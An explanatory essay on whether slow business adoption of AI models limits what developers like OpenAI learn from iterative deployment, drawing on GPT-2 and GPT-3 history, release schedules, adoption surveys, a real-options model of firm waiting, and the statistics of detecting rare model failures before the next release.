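# Whether slow adoption of AI undermines learning from iterative deployment

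## What iterative deployment promises and where a gap can open

Iterative deployment is a safety strategy in which an AI developer releases models in steps, watches how each one fails in real use, and applies the lessons before a stronger model arrives. OpenAI has repeatedly defended it in public. The strategy works only if people use the models. If companies and individuals adopt a new model slowly, or give it only easy and superficial tasks, its more serious failures may not appear until its successor is out. The question is whether this happens and how much it reduces safety.

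GPT-3 is an early example of a company learning from real use. In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers build on the language model through an API, which passed their text to the model on OpenAI's computers. Staff had prepared for dangers such as misleading political content, and they capped the length of the generated text because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and colleagues then at OpenAI, reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes ranged well beyond propaganda and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study showed that the length cap had little effect on violations, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. This is a company's account of its own product,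 but it gains some credibility by recording the company's wrong guesses. If GPT-3 had found few customers in those two years, those guesses would probably have shaped the next model's safeguards too.

An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An evaluation is any organised test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

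Evaluations are the main alternative to learning from use, but Brundage and colleagues found the existing ones inadequate. Some benchmarks measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations. Others asked multiple-choice questions when customers wanted free text, or used prompts in a style that customers seldom wrote. The case for iterative deployment rests on the limits of evaluations, which can't be written for misuses that no one has thought of.

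### From GPT-2 to a stated principle

OpenAI used a version of this strategy before it had a name for it. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues said they would publish only a much smaller version because they feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

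In May OpenAI moved to staged release, opening a model first to a few users and widening access as evidence comes in. It released GPT-2 in successively larger versions, giving the public a medium-sized model while selected partners studied the two largest. In August it published the third version, with 774 million parameters. It said that partners' research and the observed use of that version would influence whether it published the full model, and that signs of malicious use could change its plan.

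OpenAI released the full model in November. It reported a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

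Anyone could download the published versions of GPT-2 and run them privately, so OpenAI learned of misuse only when somebody talked about it. Its quantitative findings came from surveys and laboratory studies. GPT-2 therefore shows that a developer can release a model in stages and pause between them, but it is weak evidence that real use at one stage taught much about the next. Pausing also did not stop others from building similar models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its stages partly to give the field a worked example of staged release.

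Four years later, *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) turned the practice into OpenAI's general plan for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company proposed to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. It said it would significantly change its approach to continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race.

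The fullest justification for iterative deployment came in 2025, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of the path to AGI. In the discontinuous view, AI systems jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones. Experience with today's systems then teaches developers little about the systems that matter, and the best they can do is practice by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, but added that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Much of the strategy's value depends on how far those insights carry over.

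OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the discontinuous way of thinking. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage disputed this. Brundage had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and had since left the company. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considered iterative deployment already. He also thought the new account was dangerous in practice because it put the burden of proof on those who raise concerns, so that a company keeps shipping unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent harm.

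The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In a report that August, quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI's researchers explained that they staggered the releases to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". That is very nearly the continuous view of 2025. His summary does simplify the start, however. In February OpenAI said only that it would withhold the trained model and discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not announce a sequence of releases, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revision of the company's stance. Brundage is also a party to the argument, since he co-wrote both the February announcement and the May update.

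In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from the same history. He argued that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing it in steps was to test whether they were justified while it was still possible to stop. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He also distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers has better options if something goes wrong, and so can responsibly move more aggressively. GPT-2 was released openly, while GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers, which is one reason OpenAI learned so much more about the misuse of GPT-3.

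### Three aims in one strategy

In 2025, OpenAI gave three reasons for iterative deployment: to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to let people benefit from AI. These aims often coincide, but slow adoption affects each differently.

The effect of slow adoption on benefits is the simplest to judge. If a hospital adopts a useful model a year late, its patients wait a year longer for the benefits, so the loss is roughly proportional to the delay. The effect on adaptation is harder to judge. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI wanted people, policymakers and institutions to have time to understand what is happening and to experience the good and bad sides of the systems for themselves. Slow adoption gives them more time but less first-hand experience.

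Learning about failures is the aim most relevant here, and developers need to do it in time to correct one model's weaknesses before releasing the next. They may fail to do this even while many people are adapting well and already benefiting. Conversely, a small group of heavy users may expose a serious flaw in a week, long before most of society has noticed the model.

### The loop and its assumptions

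Learning from deployment takes five steps, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Step | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer opens a model to users | Failures that the evaluations missed do limited harm, and the developer can still restrict the model |
| Use | People give the model real tasks | Enough tasks, of the kinds that will matter later, arrive soon after release |
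| Failure | The model misbehaves, or somebody misuses it | The weakness already exists in the current model and comes up often enough to be seen |
| Notice | Somebody recognises the failure and the developer hears of it | The failure leaves a trace that a person or a monitoring system can interpret |
| Correction | The developer finds the cause and changes the next model or its safeguards | Time remains before the next release, and the remedy still works on a stronger model |

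Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches at OpenAI, resigned from the company. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right about the stakes, faster adoption would not fix the problem with iterative deployment, because the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

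A model's exposure to a kind of task is the number of real tasks of that kind it has done. The more exposure it has, the more chances it has had to show a failure. A model can have enormous exposure to requests for help with an email and almost none to managing a payroll unsupervised. The total number of users is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular weakness has had a chance to appear.

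How much a developer notices depends heavily on how it releases the model. With the API, OpenAI could review customers' plans, limit their volume of use and detect violations on its own systems. With the downloadable GPT-2, it had to rely on what others chose to report.

Correction is the step at which time runs out. The feedback window is the time between two model releases, less the time needed to notice, understand and fix a failure:

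*feedback window = time between releases − (time to notice + time to understand + time to fix)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releases are six months apart, and that it takes one month to notice a failure, one to understand it and two to fix it. That leaves a two-month window after each release in which a failure must occur to be fixed before the next one. A failure that first occurs in the third month will carry over to the next model, and a business that needs five months to connect the model to its accounts will start using it too late to reveal failures that can be fixed in time. If releases are three months apart, even a failure on the first day comes too late, because noticing, understanding and fixing it takes four months.

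The formula is stricter than practice in two respects. Some remedies do not have to wait for a new model. OpenAI, for example, changed its usage policies and misuse detection while GPT-3 remained in service. A late lesson can also still help the release after next. Other remedies have to go into training. Brundage and colleagues admitted that the company had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and had filtered toxic material from its training data less aggressively than it might have. After seeing real outputs, they built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or violence, and used them to clean the data for later models. Such a correction misses the next model if the lesson arrives after training has begun. The last assumption is that the remedy still works on a stronger model. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative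 told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be so similar.

### Two gaps behind the word "deployment"

A model may count as deployed once customers can buy it, whether or not they use it and whatever they use it for. Adoption lag is the delay between a model's public release and its use at a given breadth or depth. Breadth is the number of people or organisations that use the model. Depth is how much they let it do. The deepest adoption is deep integration, in which a model has standing access to tools, data and systems and its output feeds into other work. An insurer whose staff ask a chatbot to polish letters has adopted a model broadly but shallowly. If the same insurer lets an agent read claims, query its databases and approve payments, different things can go wrong, and the developer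 can learn about them only after the insurer has made the change.

A second gap, the internal-public gap, opens before the public has access. It is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. For nine months in 2019, OpenAI held the full GPT-2 model while outsiders without a partnership had only smaller versions. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it might restrict a risky model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. It now also counts use by its own staff as deployment. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that limited internal use of a new model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

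The two gaps interrupt the loop at different points. Under adoption lag, the model is available, but it gets too little exposure or the wrong kind. Under an internal-public gap, the model may be in heavy daily use, but only by its developer's employees and perhaps a few partners. Their tasks and habits differ from those of a hospital or a bank, and outsiders cannot report failures of a model they have never used.

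Narrowing one gap can widen the other. A developer that releases each model as soon as it is ready narrows the internal-public gap, but gives customers less time with each model before the next one replaces it. If it waits until customers have caught up, its own staff may move further ahead of them. Both gaps can also be open at once. For example, an insurer may still be learning to use last year's model for letters while the developer's engineers hand their work to an unreleased one.

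## How fast models are released and how slowly companies take them up

Whether a failure is discovered within the feedback window depends on how often developers replace their models and how soon customers use each one for serious work. Release dates are public, but adoption is harder to measure, and the usual statistics count very different things.

### The pace of release

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 came next, and GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April 2026. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the new model could plan, use tools and check its own output with less supervision. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* (2026),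 the company updated Sol, a cheaper model, to version 6.1 a few weeks later and released GPT-6.2 versions of both in mid-November. OpenAI released nine new versions in the fifteen months after GPT-5, or one about every seven weeks, though the two Astra versions were about ten weeks apart.

Version numbers are a rough unit, because the company chooses them and need not make the steps equal. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how long a model stays the most capable one from any developer. The median is about seven weeks. The match with OpenAI's numbering is a coincidence, because Epoch starts a new count whenever any company takes the lead. A firm that stays with one supplier may see fewer changes than Epoch's figure suggests.

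Capability may also be rising faster than the release dates suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

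The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of one that Epoch publishes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

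METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally.

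The doubling may overstate the real change. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The evidence for some speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, took much the same position in a reply quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

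METR measured capability rather than release frequency, so the effect on the feedback loop depends on how a developer responds to faster progress. If the developer keeps the same interval between releases, each model differs more from its predecessor, and lessons from one model must apply across a larger change. If each release instead adds the same amount of capability as before, doubling the rate of progress halves the interval. In the invented example earlier, shortening the interval from six months to three left no feedback window.

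A developer can also keep its gains in-house. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would be consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, so much of it has so far widened the gap between internal and public models. The Straits Times reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January.

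### Broad use and deep use

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT, then less than three years old, had 800 million weekly users, about twice the number the company had reported that February. A weekly user is anyone who uses ChatGPT at least once in a week, so a student who asks one question counts as much as an analyst who works in it all day.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than developers have released new models. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks, and *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) follows the results. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the question. The survey counts firms, not workers or tasks, so a bakery that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot counts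 the same as a bank that screens every loan application with AI. Because most American businesses are small, the share mainly reflects small firms.

The closest figure for deeper use comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling suggests that a company has gone beyond a trial, but heavy use in one department may be enough to qualify. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was 37%, no higher than a year earlier.

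A common reading of such numbers, that AI use spread quickly but deepened slowly, fits consumers well but businesses less well. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly four in five American firms still reported no recent use. Business use has also deepened. Large companies' use of agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while the share of firms using AI in the Census survey rose by 4 points in eight months. The two surveys cover different populations, so they do not prove that depth is now growing faster than breadth, but the rise in agent use is evidence against the idea that companies are stuck at the chatbot stage.

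The earnings figure suggests the opposite. If companies had moved agents into their core work, more of them would probably have noticed an effect on profit, though profits can lag behind use for other reasons, such as the cost of the change. Neither survey measures the number of tasks, the tools an agent may use or its access to a company's data, and exposure depends on all three. The statistics can therefore show that deep integration has spread to more companies, but not whether any particular model has been used that way enough to reveal a failure. They also average over large differences between sectors and firm sizes, which affect whose failures developers see.

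### Why a firm may wait for the next model

Adopting a model takes time because a company has to choose a supplier, agree terms, review security, connect the model to its systems and retrain staff. OpenAI's customers get little time for this kind of work when it retires a model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT but only 30 before removing GPT-4.5. A company whose security team needs three months to approve a change could meet the first deadline but not the second.

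In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) argues that even a company with no such friction may rationally hold back, and that faster progress can make it wait longer. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that the subject may affect its investments. His paper is purely theoretical and draws on real options theory, which assigns a value to being able to postpone an irreversible investment.

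The model has two dates. The best available AI has capability *m₀* today and an uncertain capability *M* at the later date, with expected value *μ*. The firm's own capability, *k₀*, covers the quality of its data, its understanding of its workflows and its skill at checking AI output. The firm earns *A* × *k* × *m* from AI in each period, where *A* measures the importance of the task, so a better AI model is worth more to a firm that is ready to use it. Full deployment has a one-time cost *I* for integration, security controls and redesigned processes, which the firm cannot recover.

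The firm chooses among three actions today:

- If it deploys, it pays *I*, earns from today's AI and learns *d* from running it. Its installed system captures only a fraction *ρ* of the improvement that comes later, because engineers have built it around the current model.
- If it runs a pilot, it pays a smaller cost *p*, earns nothing yet and raises its own capability by *ℓ*. At the later date it deploys only if that would pay.
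- If it waits, it spends nothing and learns nothing. It too can deploy at the later date if that would pay.

With a discount factor *δ* for money that arrives later, the values of the three actions are:

*Deploy = A k₀ m₀ − I + δ A (k₀ + d) [m₀ + ρ (μ − m₀)]*

*Pilot = −p + δ E[max(A (k₀ + ℓ) M − I, 0)]*

*Wait = δ E[max(A k₀ M − I, 0)]*

*E* is the average over all the values *M* might take. The formula uses *max* because a firm that has not yet committed can refuse a bad deal at the later date, which a firm that has already deployed cannot do.

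Tewari illustrates the model with invented values: *A* = 1, *k₀* = 0.8, *m₀* = 1, *I* = 2, *δ* = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, *ℓ* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.12. In one case, the firm expects the next generation to have capability 1.8 and its installed system to capture 20% of the improvement. Deploying earns 0.8 today and costs 2. At the later date the system runs at an effective capability of 1.16, which is worth 1.102 after discounting. The total is a loss of 0.098. The table gives this case and three others.

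| Expected next capability | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

The first two rows show what Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. When the firm expects a better successor, deploying today goes from a small loss to a small profit. But the value of a pilot rises about five times as much, so the firm has a stronger reason not to commit. An extra unit of expected progress raises the value of deploying today in proportion to *ρ* × (*k₀* + *d*), which is 0.2 here. It raises the value of a pilot in proportion to (*k₀* + *ℓ*) × the probability that later deployment pays, which is 1.2 times that probability. With these numbers, faster progress raises the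 value of the pilot more whenever later deployment has more than a one-in-six chance of paying.

Under Tewari's formulas, if the next generation's expected capability is 1.8, immediate deployment is worthwhile only if the firm's installed system can capture at least 48% of the coming improvement. If the expected capability is 2.4, the minimum rises to 73%. Greater uncertainty about the next generation's capability, with the same expected average, also weakens the case for immediate deployment, because it makes pilots and waiting more valuable but leaves the value of deploying unchanged.

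Tewari assumes his numbers rather than estimating them, and one assumption favors pilots. He assumes that a pilot teaches the firm twice as much as full deployment (0.4 against 0.2), although he grants that running a system in production may teach more. If the figure for pilots is also 0.2, the pilot's value in the first row falls to about −0.05 and waiting becomes the best action. In the second row, the pilot's value falls to about 0.33, which still beats the alternatives. The argument against committing early still holds, but the argument for pilots is weaker. This matters for safety because the developer learns nothing from a firm that waits.

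Competition pushes the other way, because a firm that loses customers while it waits has a reason to deploy sooner. Tewari simply subtracts this loss from the value of waiting or piloting. He does not model how rivals watch and react to each other, which he leaves to later work. Real-world evidence that firms wait is thin. He cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022, and who interpreted this partly as waiting. That finding concerns investment as a whole, so it shows only that such caution is plausible.

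If Tewari is right, firms only pilot the current model, on few tasks and under close supervision, and save full deployment, with real data and real money, for its successor. That is awkward for iterative deployment. If firms repeated the calculation at every generation, deep integration would always come one model late. Tewari's model cannot show whether they would, because it covers only two dates, a limit Tewari acknowledges. A firm that has learned enough from one pilot may well commit at the next opportunity.

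### What happens to use when a model is replaced

Users do not always have to start over when a model is replaced. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for well over a year, but it kept the three later models in the table for about six months or less.

| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | About four months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | About six months |
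| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026, as announced | 174 days |

OpenAI gave about four weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-5.5 on 14 October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that the retirement applied to every subscription plan in ChatGPT, its workplace version ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that GPT-5.6 is due to be retired on 23 December, and quotes OpenAI's rule that it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back". The plan to retire GPT-5.6 suggests that GPT-5.5 was retired on schedule, but does not confirm it.

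Suppose a company took 120 days to approve GPT-5.5 and connect ChatGPT Work to its files. It would have started using them for real work on about 21 August. GPT-6 Astra came out roughly two weeks later, and GPT-5.5 was due to be withdrawn after 54 days. Any failure that took a month of use to appear would have surfaced after Astra's release. Reporting it could still have helped improve a later model, but would have been too late to change Astra before release.

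When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through the API, according to its post *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies that build software on a model can therefore keep using it longer than people who use OpenAI's apps. When these companies delay switching, OpenAI gains more experience with the old model and less with the new one.

Within ChatGPT, the move to a new model can be almost automatic. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2, users' existing conversations continued on the matching version of GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI had earlier made a lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default for everyone, and paying customers could keep GPT-5.3 for only three more months (Quartz, 2026). Because these were drop-in upgrades, which users did not have to choose or adapt to, GPT-5.5 was used in an enormous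 number of ordinary conversations within days. If it had been worse than its predecessor at, say, answering medical questions, OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding out quickly.

The same can happen inside companies that design for it. Tewari's fraction *ρ* is high when a company keeps the model separate from its data connections, tests and security controls, so that engineers can replace the model without changing the rest. Such a company does most of the work of adoption only once. Each new model is then deeply integrated from the start, with the tools and permissions the company gave the earlier one, and the adoption lag may shrink to the time it takes to run a set of tests.

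When a new model can do a new kind of work, it doesn't inherit users for that work from the model it replaces. The full GPT-5.5 could operate software, conduct research online, and write and debug code, and OpenAI described it as a step change in autonomous capability. But somebody who had used GPT-5.3 to polish emails would go on using GPT-5.5 for the same task. For the model to operate a company's accounting software, an employee had to set up the access, a manager had to allow it, and both had to learn which jobs it could do unsupervised. The model therefore began with almost no exposure to that work, however many users it had inherited. Headline user numbers are least informative just after an upgrade, when almost all the activity reflects old habits and people have barely tried the new abilities.

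This distinction partly answers the worry that slow adoption leaves developers with too little evidence. For familiar tasks, adoption lag matters much less than surveys of companies might suggest, since existing uses carry over from one model to the next. The lag matters for abilities that are new in each generation, and developers have had the least chance to foresee how those will fail. As agents become established, some uses that are new today will also carry over to later models. A company could upgrade an agent already connected to its payroll system as easily as it now upgrades a chatbot, provided it had built the connection with upgrades in mind.

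Inherited use also has drawbacks, because models differ in ways that matter to particular people. Some subscribers complained about losing GPT-5.6, and one called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. These are only remarks on social media, but they fit the experience of anyone who has adjusted instructions and checks to suit how one model behaves. An insurer that swaps the model behind its claims agent gives the new model the database access and payment authority that staff granted after watching the old one. The developer sees the new model in deep use from the first day, while the insurer bears the risk of any fault that its existing checks miss.

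## How much use it takes to reveal a rare failure

When a model gains a new ability, its use for the new kind of work starts near zero and accumulates week by week. Whether people find a weakness before the next release depends on how fast that use accumulates and how rare the weakness is.

Suppose a model fails at a certain kind of task with probability *p*. It gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

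*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each task has a small chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tasks depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a developer needs about 3/*p* tasks, enough to expect about three failures.

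When a trial finds no cases of a side effect, medical researchers run the calculation in reverse to put an upper limit on its rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* once *n* exceeds about 30. If an agent completes 12,500 payroll runs without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 4,200. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as one sex or age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For AI models, *n* likewise has to be the number of tasks of the relevant kind.

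Real failures can be much rarer than 1 in 4,200. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI grader label a large sample of ChatGPT responses. The grader found extremist content in 2.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.1, or 1 in 50,000.

### What happens when the release interval halves

Let *T* be the number of weeks between releases and *d* the number of weeks the developer needs to notice, understand and fix a failure. The feedback window is then *T* − *d*. Suppose that use of the new kind grows by *g* extra tasks per week each week, so that customers run *g* tasks a week after one week, 2*g* after two, and so on. Plotted against time, weekly use is a rising straight line, and the total is the area of the triangle under it. The useful exposure, meaning the tasks that come early enough for a lesson to reach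 the next model, is:

*useful exposure = g (T − d)² / 2*

This example uses an invented growth rate (*g* = 1,000) and delay (*d* = 8 weeks), and a failure that occurs once in 50,000 tasks.

| Weeks between releases | Feedback window | Useful exposure | Chance of a failure in time | Chance of a failure before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 18 weeks | 162,000 tasks | 96% | Over 99% |
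| 13 | 5 weeks | 12,500 tasks | 22% | 82% |

Halving the interval between releases cuts total use to a quarter but useful exposure to a thirteenth, because the delay removes the last weeks before a model's replacement, when use is heaviest. With 13 weeks between releases, the failure will probably still occur, but there is a nearly 60% chance that it will first occur after the window has closed. If releases are seven weeks apart, the recent average for OpenAI, an eight-week delay leaves no window.

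The squared term also makes a quick response more valuable than quick adoption. In the 13-week case, doubling the growth of use raises the chance of a timely failure from 22% to 39%. Halving the response delay to four weeks, with growth unchanged, raises it to 56%. Developers have limited influence over how fast customers connect a model to their payroll, but they can hire more people to investigate reports.

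### Where the example is too simple

The calculation treats all tasks as independent and equally risky. It still holds if the risk varies, as long as each task is drawn independently from the same mixture, because only the average risk matters. It breaks down when failures cluster among a few customers. Suppose the weakness appears only with an unusual database setup that 1 customer in 100 has, and that the model fails there once in 500 tasks. The average failure rate is still 1 in 50,000. But if only 50 customers have adopted the model for this work, there is a 61% chance that none of them has that setup, in which case no amount of use by them will reveal the failure. For clustered failures, a developer learns more from new customers than from heavier use by existing ones.

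The example also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only one in ten, the effective rate drops to 1 in 500,000, and the 26-week schedule gives a 28% chance of seeing the failure in time instead of 96%. Straight-line growth is another simplification. If companies start slowly and then speed up, fewer tasks fall in the early weeks, and the short interval gives an even lower chance of seeing the failure in time. A rush of users at launch would raise that chance.

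The assumption that every model starts from zero exaggerates the problem most. If customers move their existing work to a new model, it begins with some weekly volume *r*, and useful exposure becomes *r*(*T* − *d*) + *g*(*T* − *d*)²/2. Suppose the interval is still 13 weeks and all use carries over. The first model reaches 13,000 tasks a week by the time it is replaced, so the second starts at that volume and does 77,500 tasks within its window. Its chance of revealing the failure in time is 79%, and the third model's is 94%. If only half the use carries over each time, the second model has a 59% chance, and the chance for later models rises towards 79%.

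When releases are frequent, the danger is greatest in the first generation or two after an ability appears. By the third or fourth, a fast schedule can produce plenty of evidence about that ability, provided customers have built their systems to make swapping models easy. But by then the newest model may have another ability that customers have not yet used.

### Harms that take time

More users can compensate for a harm's rarity but not for its latency, the time it takes to develop in one person or system. Suppose a harm appears only after 20 weeks of regular use by the same person. With a 26-week interval and an eight-week delay, the feedback window is 18 weeks, so nobody reaches the 20th week in time, even if the model has a hundred million users. A 52-week interval gives a 44-week window, long enough for people who start in the first 24 weeks to reveal the harm.

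Drug trials face the same problem. A trial of 10,000 patients who take a drug for one week and a trial of 200 who take it for 50 weeks both provide 10,000 patient-weeks of data, but only the smaller trial can detect damage that takes six months to appear. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking, when a study reports zero events, how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked.

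Checks on single responses also miss problems that develop over time. Williams and colleagues' grader classed GPT-5.4 responses under emotional reliance at a rate of 32.1 per 100,000. It labelled only the last response in each conversation, so the results could not show whether a person had come to depend on ChatGPT over several months. Agents raise the same problem, since errors that build up over a three-day job will not appear in a thousand ten-minute jobs.

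Automatic upgrades help a little, because a person who moves from one model to the next without a break keeps adding weeks of use, so a slow harm can still appear. But the developer then has to work out which of several models contributed to it.

### From a sighting to a diagnosis

A developer cannot tell from a single failure how common the problem is. One failure in 12,500 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 490,000. The reported failure may also be a false alarm. If a monitoring system wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 50,000, then 100,000 tasks yield about ten false alarms and two real failures.

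For this reason Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT responses would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses.

Requiring more sightings lengthens the interval that a developer needs. With the growth rate, delay and failure rate of the earlier example, and no use carried over, a 95% chance of enough timely sightings requires the following:

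| Sightings needed | Useful exposure | Weeks between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 tasks | 25 |
| 3 | 315,000 tasks | 33 |
| 10 | 785,000 tasks | 48 |

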